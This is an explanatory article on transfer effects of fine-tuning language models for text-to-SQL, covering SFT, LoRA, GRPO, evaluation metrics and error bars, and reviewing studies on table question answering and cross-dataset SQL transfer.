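# Does fine-tuning a language model on one task help or harm related tasks?

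## What does it mean for training on one task to transfer to another?

Transfer is the effect that training a model on one task has on its performance at another. The task used for training is the source task, and the task used for testing is the target task. In fine-tuning, developers take a language model that already handles many kinds of text and train it further on examples of one task, such as turning questions into database queries. The model usually gets better at that task, but its scores on related tasks may rise, stay the same or fall.

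The starting model is the model before the fine-tuning under study. It may be a raw model, which has only learned to continue text, or one its developers have already trained to follow instructions.

### Two tasks on one table

Text-to-SQL is the task of writing a query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases, that answers a question in ordinary words. Table question answering is the task of giving the answer itself. A small invented table called `ferries` illustrates both.

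| name | route | year_built | seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | North | 1998 | 240 |
| Birch | South | 2007 | 180 |
| Cedar | North | 2015 | 320 |
| Dogwood | Island | 2004 | 150 |
| Elm | North | 2019 | 210 |

Question: how many seats do the North-route ferries built after 2010 have in total?

A text-to-SQL model should write:

`SELECT SUM(seats) FROM ferries WHERE route = 'North' AND year_built > 2010;`

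The database software runs this query and returns 530. In table question answering, the model itself has to find the Cedar and Elm rows, add 320 and 210, and reply "530".

| Skill | Text-to-SQL | Table question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Finding columns | Needed | Needed |
| Filtering | Write the condition | Pick out the rows |
| Aggregating | Name the operation | Do the arithmetic |
| Seeing the data | Often only table and column names | The rows themselves |
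| Output | A query | A number, name or phrase |

A database's schema is the list of its tables and columns. The sample prompts in Gao, Wang and colleagues (2023), *Text-to-SQL Empowered by Large Language Models*, show the schema but no rows. The system in *Agentic LLMs for Question Answering over Tabular Data* (2025), however, adds a few sample rows to the prompt.

A model's input affects the mistakes it makes. *SynTQA* (Zhang, Luu and Zhao, 2024) asked which nation finished higher in a table that listed Greenland as 3rd and Mexico as 5th. The text-to-SQL model looked for the larger number and wrongly returned Mexico, while the model that read the cells correctly answered Greenland. Direct answering was instead weak at arithmetic, such as counting and summing, which was involved in 61% of its errors. Those models predate 2025, but the two tasks still divide the work between model and database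 in the same way.

Researchers commonly score text-to-SQL with two metrics. Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same result as the reference query. Exact match compares the queries themselves. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey by Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), defines a strict version in which a query fails if it has the same conditions as the reference in a different order. *Do LLMs Align with My Task?*, by Rafiei, Heisler and colleagues (2025), uses a looser version that treats each clause as an unordered set, so reordered conditions pass. Even this version fails some correct queries. For example, `SELECT MAX(seats) FROM ferries` and a query that sorts the ferries by seats and keeps the top value both return 320, but they do not match.

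Execution accuracy can instead pass a wrong query. On the ferry table, a query that omits the route condition still returns the right answer, 530, because both ferries built after 2010 serve the North route. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) contains a similar case with a missing salary filter. In *ETM*, Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024) tested nine models and found that the two kinds of metric could wrongly pass up to 23.0% of queries and wrongly fail up to 28.9%.

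For direct answers, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the answer string matched the reference. A model that replies to the ferry question with a correct SQL query therefore scores zero, even though the query captures the question's meaning.

### Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainers supply a prompt x and a reference answer with tokens y₁ to y_N. They measure how probable the model makes each answer token, given the prompt and the reference tokens before it. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

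L = −(1/N) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their negative natural logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 0.22. The loss is the average of these, 0.34, and most of it comes from the token with the lowest probability. For text-to-SQL, Rafiei and colleagues instead sum over the tokens of each query and average over examples, which gives long queries more weight.

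The loss measures only how likely the model is to produce the reference wording. If the reference query puts the route condition first, a model that is more likely to start with the year has a higher loss, even though both queries would return 530. Supervised fine-tuning therefore teaches the content and form of an answer together.

Training lowers the loss by many small changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In the simplest scheme, each step follows this rule:

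new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient for a weight is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. According to the *lora primer*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, the learning rate is usually the most important setting in an experiment. With the same data, a higher rate generally moves the model further from where it started.

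Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small added set. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W₀, with d rows and k columns. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) replaces W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is small. When d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, W₀ holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the original when training begins.

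LoRA leaves the old weights unchanged, but it doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its old abilities while the added weights are in use. The product BA acts on every input that passes through the layer, including inputs that have nothing to do with SQL, so behaviour on other tasks can change. Subtracting BA restores the starting model.

LoRA often matches full fine-tuning on the source task. In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), it did so on small and medium-sized datasets but learned less efficiently once a dataset exceeded the capacity of the added weights. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so a comparison that uses the same rate for both may reflect the choice of rate more than the difference between the methods.

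### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy a reference answer. Reinforcement learning (RL) scores the model's own attempts and makes the better ones more likely. In text-to-SQL, the score can come from running the query on the database, with 1 for the right result and 0 otherwise. Dave and colleagues report that RL with such rewards has emerged since 2025 and that many of the strongest systems on public leaderboards are now built on it.

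A widely used form of RL is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The model answers the same question several times, and the trainer compares each reward with the group's average. Here are four invented attempts at the ferry question:

| Attempt | Result | Reward | Reward minus average | Divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct query | 530 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
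| Counts ferries instead of adding seats | 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Leaves out the year condition | 770 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Names a column that does not exist | Error | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The four rewards have an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, which is used as the spread. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the first attempt and lowers it for the other three, using the values in the last column as multipliers. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed not dividing by the spread, which would keep the multipliers at +0.75 and −0.25. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 attempts per question and added a penalty that grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model.

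With this method, a flaw in the scoring rule can cause training to reinforce mistakes. For example, an attempt that left out the route condition would return 530 and receive a reward of 1.

If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every reward equals the average and the question provides no training signal. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight attempts at problems from a large maths set. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, continues to raise the probability of the reference wording even on questions the model already answers correctly in other words.

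### Defining and measuring transfer

Transfer is a difference between two scores on the target task:

transfer = score after training on the source task − score before

If a model answers 60% of table questions correctly before text-to-SQL training and 57% afterwards, the transfer is −3 percentage points. A fall like this is called negative transfer. The comparison is valid only if the test questions, the prompt and the scoring rule are the same both times.

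The result also depends on the starting model. If a raw model goes from 20% to 50% after the same training, its transfer is +30 points, but it answers fewer questions correctly than the model that fell to 57%. Some of its gain may come from learning to stop after a short answer, which a model trained to follow instructions can already do.

Source and target can lie at four distances from each other. The examples here assume that the model trained on one text-to-SQL dataset.

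| Distance | Example of a target | What differs from training |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the same dataset | Questions held back from training | The questions, and often the databases |
| Another dataset of the same task | A different text-to-SQL collection | Also the phrasing and the style of SQL |
| A related task | Table question answering | Also the form of the answer |
| General abilities | Mathematics, following instructions | Almost everything |

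Transfer at the second distance is cross-dataset transfer. The labels that papers commonly use do not match these distances. Gao and colleagues call text-to-SQL "cross-domain" when the target database does not appear among the examples, which can be the case even if the examples and the test question come from the same dataset. Shao and colleagues trained on two mathematics datasets and counted all their other benchmarks as out-of-domain, although those were also mathematics tests. So a claim that a model "generalises out of domain" may refer to a slightly different set of maths problems or to an entirely different skill.

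Reports of transfer also mix percentage points with relative change, which is measured as a percentage of the starting score. A rise from 40% to 50% is a gain of 10 percentage points, or a relative gain of 25%. A rise from 80% to 90% is also 10 points, but a relative gain of only 12.5%. Relative figures make changes from a low base look large. They also differ by direction, so a fall from 50% back to 40% is a 20% loss even though it undoes the 25% gain.

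Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, took 100 questions from BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL dataset, and corrected human annotators' errors in the questions and reference queries. One system's score rose from 62% to 81%, a gain of 19 percentage points, or 31% in relative terms, although the system itself had not changed. They found such errors in 52.8% of the examples in an official subset of BIRD. A larger test would not remove the uncertainty these errors cause.

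A larger test does reduce sampling error, the part of a score that depends on which questions happened to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. For answers marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on n questions is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 60% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 57% to 63%.

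The fall from 60% to 57% is a difference between two scores that each have a standard error. If a reader knows only the two scores, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, about 2.2 points. The 95% interval for the transfer then runs from −7.3 to +1.3 points, so the training may have done harm or had no effect.

Miller recommends comparing the two models question by question when both have answered the same test. Suppose that 70 questions went from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. The transfer is still −3 points, but the 890 unchanged questions no longer add noise. The standard error drops to about 1.0 point and the interval runs from −5.0 to −1.0, which is reasonable evidence of a real fall.

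These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but several questions about the same table probably are not. Miller found that accounting for such grouping tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage. The formulas also omit variation between training runs. Two runs that differ only in the order of their examples produce somewhat different models, so measuring a transfer effect of two or three points requires repeated training as well as a long test.

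## Does learning to write SQL make a model better or worse at answering questions about tables?

Training on SQL queries alone lowered the scores of three small language models on questions about tables, but the drop was larger than sampling error for only one of them. When the training also included written reasoning and a round of reinforcement learning, all three ended above their starting scores. Both results come from *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning* (Stoisser, Martell and Fauqueur, 2025). The paper was first posted as a preprint in April 2025, and the workshop version published in July added a third model and a second table test and reported different scores.

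### The experiment and its two sets of results

In the preprint, Stoisser and colleagues start from two models. One is a LLaMA model with 8 billion weights that DeepSeek had distilled from its stronger reasoning model R1, meaning DeepSeek trained it on long written solutions produced by R1. They used a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight. The other is Alibaba's Qwen-7B-Instruct, an instruction-following model that is neither distilled nor compressed.

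They tested each model in four states:

1. before any further training;
2. after SFT on bare queries from Clinton, a collection of 26 text-to-SQL datasets ("plain SFT" below);
3. after SFT on Clinton examples in which written reasoning accompanies the query;
4. after GRPO on a different text-to-SQL dataset, BIRD, starting from the model in state 3.

OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the reasoning for state 3. A second model checked it, and the researchers kept about 3,500 examples that passed.

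The training included no table question answering. The researchers tested that skill with *CRT-QA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a test built on Wikipedia tables. Its questions take several steps and often need judgement as well as lookup. For example, to answer whether being in the Bundesliga increases a team's chances of competing in Europe, the model must first decide what in the table would indicate those chances.

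The preprint reports these scores, in percent:

| Model and training | Clinton (SQL) | BIRD (SQL) | CRT-QA (table questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, before | 37.4 | 2.8 | 41.3 |
| LLaMA, plain SFT | 62.1 | 1.3 | 33.7 |
| LLaMA, SFT with reasoning | 56.3 | 4.7 | 43.7 |
| LLaMA, then GRPO | 57.0 | 8.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen, before | 46.1 | 11.9 | 49.0 |
| Qwen, plain SFT | 56.6 | 6.1 | 45.3 |
| Qwen, SFT with reasoning | 53.6 | 9.5 | 45.2 |
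| Qwen, then GRPO | 52.2 | 15.5 | 56.1 |

Plain SFT raised scores on its source task, Clinton, by 24.7 points for LLaMA and 10.5 for Qwen. On CRT-QA the two models lost 7.6 and 3.7 points, and their BIRD scores roughly halved. BIRD is also a SQL dataset, so those scores should have risen if the models had simply exchanged skill at direct answers for skill at SQL.

Written reasoning raised LLaMA's CRT-QA score back to slightly above its starting point but did not change Qwen's. The GRPO stage then added about 11 points to each model's score.

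The workshop version adds Qwen-2.5-14B and a table test from *TableBench* (2024). Stoisser and colleagues used only the fact-checking questions, one of the benchmark's four categories.

| Model and training | Clinton | BIRD | CRT-QA | TableBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 8B, before | 44.4 | 8.1 | 43.3 | 57.1 |
| LLaMA 8B, plain SFT | 62.1 | 3.0 | 33.7 | 49.9 |
| LLaMA 8B, SFT with reasoning | 56.3 | 9.1 | 47.7 | 57.2 |
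| LLaMA 8B, then GRPO | 57.0 | 14.2 | 58.1 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 7B, before | 56.1 | 18.9 | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| Qwen 7B, plain SFT | 66.6 | 9.3 | 45.3 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT with reasoning | 59.6 | 19.1 | 46.2 | 53.8 |
| Qwen 7B, then GRPO | 59.9 | 23.1 | 54.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen 14B, before | 55.1 | 22.9 | 56.1 | 60.7 |
| Qwen 14B, plain SFT | 68.6 | 19.7 | 52.2 | 57.8 |
| Qwen 14B, SFT with reasoning | 58.6 | 23.5 | 52.8 | 60.6 |
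| Qwen 14B, then GRPO | 59.2 | 27.2 | 59.2 | 63.3 |

As in the preprint, plain SFT raised every model's score on Clinton and lowered its scores on everything else. LLaMA's overall relative gain on CRT-QA is 34% in both versions, but the 7B Qwen model's gain falls from 14.5% (7.1 points) in the preprint to 10% (5.0 points). The 14B model gained 3.1 points.

The two versions also score answers differently. In the preprint, o3-mini judged every answer, including the SQL, because the researchers lacked full access to the databases. In the workshop version, they ran the BIRD queries, checked CRT-QA answers for an exact match with the reference, and used an AI judge only for Clinton. The gains on BIRD and CRT-QA remained, so a lenient judge can't fully explain them.

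Some details remain unclear. Three of the eight CRT-QA scores are identical to the decimal in both versions, even though an AI judge and an exact-match rule would normally score some answers differently. The limitations section of the workshop version still names o3-mini as the judge for both table tests. The preprint's appendix lists a "Qwen-16B" in place of the 7B model.

### Is the fall larger than sampling error?

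The answer depends on how many questions the models answered, which Stoisser and colleagues do not report. CRT-QA has 1,000 questions, 744 answerable and 256 deliberately unanswerable. *TabTracer* (2026), a later system for reasoning over tables, used a test set of 728. The intervals below assume 728 questions and use the previous section's formula for two separate scores.

| Model | Change on CRT-QA | Points | 95% interval |
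|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 8B | After plain SFT | −9.6 | −14.6 to −4.6 |
| Qwen 7B | After plain SFT | −3.7 | −8.8 to +1.4 |
| Qwen 14B | After plain SFT | −3.9 | −9.0 to +1.2 |
| LLaMA 8B | After all stages | +14.8 | +9.7 to +19.9 |
| Qwen 7B | After all stages | +5.0 | −0.1 to +10.1 |
| Qwen 14B | After all stages | +3.1 | −2.0 to +8.2 |

On these figures, Qwen's fall is within sampling error. With all 1,000 questions, the interval for the 7B model would run from −8.1 to +0.7, which still includes zero. LLaMA's fall and later gain are both well outside sampling error.

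A question-by-question comparison could show whether Qwen's net loss of 3.7 points, or 27 of 728 questions, is statistically significant. It would be if fewer than about 190 answers changed between right and wrong, counting both directions, but Stoisser and colleagues give only the totals. CRT-QA's 1,000 questions also share 423 tables, so the true confidence intervals are probably somewhat wider. There are no repeated training runs either.

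The combined results are stronger evidence of harm than Qwen's CRT-QA scores alone. Plain SFT lowered scores on both table tests for all three models, and the 7B model lost 9.4 points on TableBench. These six drops are not independent, because the models answered the same questions, but all six scores would rarely fall by chance. Plain SFT therefore likely harmed Qwen's performance too, though it is uncertain by how much.

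The kind of harm is harder to identify, because both table scores depend on the form of the reply. Half of the reference answers in CRT-QA are no longer than three characters, the length of "Yes", so exact match would reject a full sentence as well as a query. TableBench uses ROUGE, which measures how many words or word sequences a reply shares with the reference. In an example from *H-STAR* (Abhyankar, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), a correct sentence about a football coach's record scores only 0.21 on one version of ROUGE, where 1 is a perfect match. Without a breakdown of the wrong answers, we can't tell which models could no longer reason about the table and which replied in the wrong form.

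### What caused the harm and the recovery?

DeepSeek had trained the LLaMA model to write out long reasoning before answering, while the Clinton examples go straight from question to query. Plain SFT may have taught the model to skip the reasoning, and CRT-QA questions are hard to answer without it. This would explain why LLaMA fell furthest on CRT-QA, and why it, unlike Qwen, recovered when the training examples included reasoning.

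Stoisser and colleagues think compression explains the difference, because distillation and 4-bit storage had weakened LLaMA's reasoning and so explicit steps helped it more than they helped Qwen. Their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. A simple check would be to have the starting model answer CRT-QA without writing out its reasoning. If its score dropped to about 34%, the loss of written reasoning would be enough to explain the fall.

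The comparison between the two kinds of SFT is also flawed because the examples with reasoning were only those that o3-mini had solved correctly, which probably made them easier and cleaner than the rest of Clinton. The researchers do not say how many bare queries they used for plain SFT, so the amount of training may have differed as well.

The GRPO stage, which always followed SFT with reasoning, introduced a new training method, a new dataset (BIRD) and new feedback, and lowered the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁶. No run continued SFT on BIRD instead, so part of the gain on table questions could come from BIRD's harder questions rather than from reinforcement learning. The rise on BIRD itself is not transfer, because the model was trained on BIRD in this stage.

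The rewards make the picture more complicated. Stoisser and colleagues describe GRPO as a way to connect correct execution of SQL with broader reasoning, but the four rewards they define do not require running the query. For the one they call execution-based, o3-mini counts the changes x that would turn the model's query into the reference query, and the reward is

R = 1/(x + 1)

The ferry query without the route condition earns 1 under a reward based on the result, but it gets 0.5 under this rule if o3-mini counts the missing condition as one change. A correct query can lose reward in the same way if it is written differently from the reference. The other rewards are based on the longest stretch of text shared with the reference, the overlap between clauses, and a quality grade from o3-mini. The appendix mentions computing rewards with the database program SQLite, but that does not match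 these definitions.

The researchers also trained the models with only text matching, which they identify as the best single reward. LLaMA scored 57.8% on CRT-QA with this reward alone and 58.1% with all four, while the 7B Qwen model scored 53.9% and 54.0%. Nearly all of the improvement on table questions therefore came without feedback on whether a query returned the right result. The other three rewards helped more with SQL, raising LLaMA's BIRD score from 11.5% to 14.2% and Qwen's from 19.6% to 23.1%.

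### Do SQL-trained models often get worse at related tasks?

Stoisser and colleagues state as a general fact in their introduction that models fine-tuned only for text-to-SQL often do worse on related tasks. They suggest that such models overfit to SQL patterns, and cite *H-STAR* in support.

In *H-STAR*, Abhyankar and colleagues prompted existing models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and Google's PaLM-2, with instructions and worked examples, without changing any weights. The model first picks out the relevant columns and rows, using both SQL and plain text. It then answers in words, with help from a SQL query if the question involves calculation.

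Researchers have compared SQL with reasoning in words, using PaLM-2 on two tests. In TabFact, the model judges whether a statement about a table is true, and in WikiTableQuestions, it gives short answers to questions about a table.

| How PaLM-2 answered | TabFact | WikiTableQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | 79.1 | 60.4 |
| SQL only | 52.1 | 42.0 |
| *H-STAR*, combining both | 86.5 | 68.6 |

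On TabFact, answering only through SQL was barely more accurate than random guessing. Abhyankar and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to irregular formatting and mixed data types in the tables. For instance, if the ferry table listed Cedar's route as "North (summer)", a query for `route = 'North'` would exclude Cedar and return 210, while a person would probably still count it.

The appendix to *H-STAR* lists fine-tuned systems, including SynTQA, which chooses between a text-to-SQL model and one that reads the table. It gives only one score per system on each test, and none from before the system was trained, so the paper does not test whether SQL fine-tuning makes a model worse at anything. It does show that models score many points lower on messy tables when they answer through SQL. Fine-tuning on SQL might push a model towards answering that way, but this is a hypothesis. The best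 evidence for the general claim is Stoisser and colleagues' own experiment.

### Writing a query and executing one

A model can also learn SQL by predicting what a query returns. In *TAPEX*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a model to imitate database software by taking a table and a SQL query and producing the result. They generated the queries and results automatically, so they needed no human-written questions for this stage.

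Training a model to execute SQL helped it answer questions about tables. *TAPEX* reached 57.5% on WikiTableQuestions, 4.8 points above earlier methods of preparing models for tables, and set new records on three other tests. With 4,344 test questions, the 95% interval for that gain runs from about +2.7 to +6.9 points. The gain is over other researchers' systems, not over the same model before it learned to execute SQL, so it does not measure how much the SQL training itself helped.

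The ferry question shows why executing and writing teach different things.

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Writing SQL | Question and column names | `SELECT SUM(seats) FROM ferries WHERE ...` |
| Executing SQL | Query and full table | 530 |
| Table question answering | Question and full table | 530 |

If Cedar had 400 seats instead of 320, the correct query would stay the same, but its result would change to 610. So a model learning to write SQL can reach a low loss without using the number of seats. A model learning to execute SQL has to find the right rows and add the right cells, and it already answers in the form that table questions require. However, writing SQL trains the model to work out what a question means, which executing SQL does not.

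Researchers have long treated *TAPEX* and training a model to write queries as separate methods. *A Survey on Text-to-SQL Parsing* (2022) contrasts *TAPEX* with GAP, which trains a model to produce SQL keywords and column names in the right places.

A model that reasons in writing can work out what its query would return. Stoisser and colleagues show the reasoning of a model asked to write a query for the most frequent pair of words in a database. The prompt contained no rows, so the model made up four, worked out which one its query would select, and concluded that the query was correct. Training on queries alone gives no practice in such checks. This may be one reason training with reasoning and GRPO carried over to table questions when plain SFT did not, although no experiment has isolated the effect.

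The influence also goes in the other direction. One yes-or-no question in CRT-QA asks whether the racing driver Pedro Rodríguez earned different points in his Lotus years than in his Ferrari years. In its reasoning, the trained model wrote a SQL-like query that subtracts the Ferrari points from the Lotus points. The query was not valid SQL, and no database ran it. The model then compared the values in words, 0 against 1, 2 or 3, and answered "Yes".

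Here the model used SQL as a notation for selecting the relevant rows, and because the SQL appeared only in its reasoning, the final answer had the right form. Stoisser and colleagues say that the model often reasoned this way on table questions, but they give no count and do not compare its accuracy with and without the SQL. They call these observations exploratory in the preprint.

### Other query languages and general abilities

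*STRuCT-LLM* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2025) extended the Novo Nordisk group's method to Cypher, a query language for graph databases, which store data as items and the links between them. Models learned SQL, Cypher or both through SFT with written reasoning, followed by GRPO.

Training on SQL alone did little for Cypher, and training on Cypher alone did little for SQL. A 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model trained on SQL gained between 0.9% and 2% on Cypher. Cypher training raised a 14B model's score on Spider, a text-to-SQL dataset, from 73.7% to 74.2%. The researchers based each score on five draws of 200 test questions. Even if all 1,000 questions had been different, the sampling error would be several times larger than the half-point gain on Spider.

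Training on both languages had larger effects. The largest model, QwQ-32B, improved by 8.5% in relative terms on TableBench and by 1.7% on questions about a knowledge graph, without training on either kind of question. These results agree with the gains in the earlier experiment but do not show what SQL alone contributed. Like the earlier models, these were trained with both written reasoning and GRPO. The SFT learning rate for the large models was 1 × 10⁻⁶, 200 times lower than in the earlier work.

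The rewards also seem to have mattered more here. When the researchers trained the 1.5B model without the reward for query structure, its question-answering scores dropped noticeably, whereas in the earlier experiment text matching alone had been almost enough for CRT-QA.

The evidence on abilities unrelated to databases is a short appendix in Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025), *TinySQL*. They built simple text-to-SQL datasets to study how small models produce queries internally, and checked whether the training had made the models too specialised. Level 1 of their data has only basic queries, level 2 adds sorting, and level 3 adds operations such as counting and averaging. Each cell below gives the SQL score followed by the general score, in percent.

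| Training | TinyStories, 33M weights | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 / 95 | 24 / 92 | 24 / 91 |
| Level 1 | 93 / 92 | 92 / 87 | 90 / 88 |
| Level 2 | 83 / 88 | 81 / 82 | 89 / 86 |
| Level 3 | 63 / 85 | 75 / 79 | 88 / 84 |

General scores fell in all nine cases, by 3 to 13 points, and they fell more when the SQL was more complex. Every level had the same number of training examples, but level 3 queries were about three times as long as level 1 queries, so complexity and length rose together. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the models kept most of their general ability.

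This check is rough. The researchers tested the smallest model's general ability on storytelling, but they don't describe the test for the other two models or say how many questions it had. The SQL scores also differ from those in the main text, where the smallest model exceeds 85% exact match on level 3, the hardest data. None of the tests involved tables, so the results don't show whether these models became better or worse at reading them. They do show losses at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, one-twentieth of the rate Stoisser and colleagues used for plain SFT.

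## Does training on one SQL dataset carry over to another?

Training on one SQL dataset can raise or lower a model's accuracy on another. In Stoisser and colleagues' experiment, plain SFT on Clinton lowered all three models' BIRD scores. Rafiei and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that a model gains when the training queries are more similar to the target queries than the queries the model wrote before training. Their measure of this difference in similarity correlated moderately with the change in accuracy for two older model families, but not for a newer family that already wrote SQL well.

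### Spider, BIRD and Gretel

The study used three text-to-SQL datasets.

| Dataset | Questions | Coverage | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 10,181 | 200 databases, 138 domains | Combines SQL operations on unfamiliar schemas |
| BIRD | 12,751 | 95 databases, 37 domains | Large, realistic databases whose stored values matter |
| Gretel | 105,850 | Synthetic, 100 domains | Easiest of the three for the models in the study |

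Spider and BIRD use different databases for training and testing, so even a test on the same dataset involves new tables. According to *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (2026), about 65% of Spider's test questions are easy or medium on its official scale. BIRD's queries are generally more complex, as *Every Step Counts* (2026) points out. For example, 776 of its 9,428 training queries use `CASE WHEN`, which treats rows differently depending on a condition. A query in this style could count the North-route ferries like this:

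`SELECT SUM(CASE WHEN route = 'North' THEN 1 ELSE 0 END) FROM ferries;`

The datasets share few whole query structures. BIRD's training set contains 32% of the distinct structures in BIRD's development set, but only 2% of those in Gretel's test set. Gretel's 100,000 training queries contain 2% of the distinct structures in BIRD's development set.

### From queries to an alignment ratio

To compare structures, Rafiei and colleagues first remove the table names, column names and values from each query. The ferry query

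`SELECT SUM(seats) FROM ferries WHERE route = 'North' AND year_built > 2010;`

becomes the template

`SELECT SUM ( ) FROM WHERE = AND >`

A query about hospitals that adds up one column under the same two kinds of condition has the same template.

Long templates rarely match in full, so the researchers split them into n-grams, which here are runs of 1 to 15 consecutive tokens, such as `WHERE = AND`. They discard any n-gram that contains no SQL keyword, starts or ends with a comma, or has unmatched brackets, then calculate how common each remaining n-gram is in each collection of queries.

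The next step is to calculate the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · log(P(i) / Q(i))

P(i) is the share of n-gram i in the target queries, and Q(i) is its share in the other collection. D is zero when P and Q are identical. It grows when n-grams that are common in the target queries are rare in the other collection.

The researchers convert the divergence into an alignment score, which is higher for a better match:

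A = exp(−D/c)

The constant c was chosen so that no score falls below 1/e, or about 0.37, so a score of 0.46 is near the bottom of the scale.

The alignment ratio divides one such score by another:

alignment ratio = A(target, training data) / A(target, starting model)

For the score in the denominator, the researchers analyse the queries that the starting model writes for the target questions. Both scores use the same c, so the ratio is above 1 exactly when the training data are closer to the target than the model's own queries are.

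Here is an invented example with only two patterns and c set to 1:

| Queries | One overall total | A total for each group | D | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Starting model | 60% | 40% | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Training data | 90% | 10% | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The alignment ratio is 0.60/0.98, or 0.61. The starting model already uses the two patterns in nearly the right proportions, and training would push it towards overall totals.

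The real scores for CodeLlama 7B, an older code model from Meta, give these ratios when the target is BIRD:

| Training data | Calculation | Ratio | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 0.74/0.49 | 1.51 | A clear gain |
| Gretel | 0.52/0.49 | 1.06 | A small gain at most |
| Spider | 0.46/0.49 | 0.94 | Little gain, or a loss |

Only the Gretel and Spider rows concern cross-dataset transfer. The predictions also depend on the starting model. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a newer model, has an alignment of 0.66 with BIRD before training, so its ratios for the same three datasets are 1.12, 0.79 and 0.70.

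The size of the training set affects the ratio too. Rafiei and colleagues took a random sample of Gretel as large as BIRD's training set. The sample's alignment with BIRD was 0.44, compared with 0.52 for all of Gretel, and this difference lowers CodeLlama 7B's ratio from 1.06 to 0.90. The sample has the same style of query but probably misses many of the rarer patterns. So a ratio below 1 can mean that a dataset is too small or that its queries are the wrong kind.

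### How well does the ratio predict accuracy?

Rafiei and colleagues compared the ratio with the percentage change in execution accuracy after SFT. A correlation (r) of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.

| Model family | r | Comparisons | 95% interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.624 | 12 | 0.08 to 0.88 |
| Qwen2 | 0.540 | 15 | 0.04 to 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.029 | 9 | −0.65 to 0.68 |

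The numbers of comparisons are inferred from the p-values in the paper (0.030, 0.037 and 0.941), and the intervals are calculated using those numbers. The ratio accounts for about 39% of the variation in accuracy changes for the first family and about 29% for the second. The intervals understate the true uncertainty because the same few models and datasets recur across the comparisons.

Fine-tuning changed the accuracy of the Qwen2.5-Coder models by less than 1% in either direction. Rafiei and colleagues attribute this to strong pretraining, which left little room for improvement. For instance, the 14B model's own queries had an alignment of 0.80 with Spider, close to the 0.81 for Spider's training data.

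These models did not improve because they had little room to, but that does not explain why they did not get worse. Some of their ratios were close to 0.5, so their performance should have dropped. A strong model may already assign high probability to most correct SQL, whatever its style, so the training loss is low and the weights change only a little. Or the training may have been too light to do damage. The paper does not give a learning rate, so it is hard to choose between these explanations. Either way, a ratio below 1 does not reliably predict harm in a model that is already good at the task.

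Alignment was a better guide to accuracy before fine-tuning than after. Before fine-tuning, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was 0.941 for the Qwen family and 0.921 for CodeLlama. Part of this correlation probably reflects the difficulty of the datasets, since most models had both their best alignment and their best accuracy on Gretel. After fine-tuning, the correlations fell to 0.674 and 0.623, but they rose to 0.861 and 0.920 when the researchers excluded every case with a ratio of 1 or less.

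### Fine-tuned models copy their training queries

Training on BIRD made the five CodeLlama and Qwen2 models write queries more like BIRD's and less like Gretel's. Their alignment with BIRD rose by 0.04 to 0.15, and their alignment with Gretel fell by 0.08 to 0.22. CodeLlama 7B's queries included 23% of the distinct templates in Gretel's test set before training and 2% afterwards.

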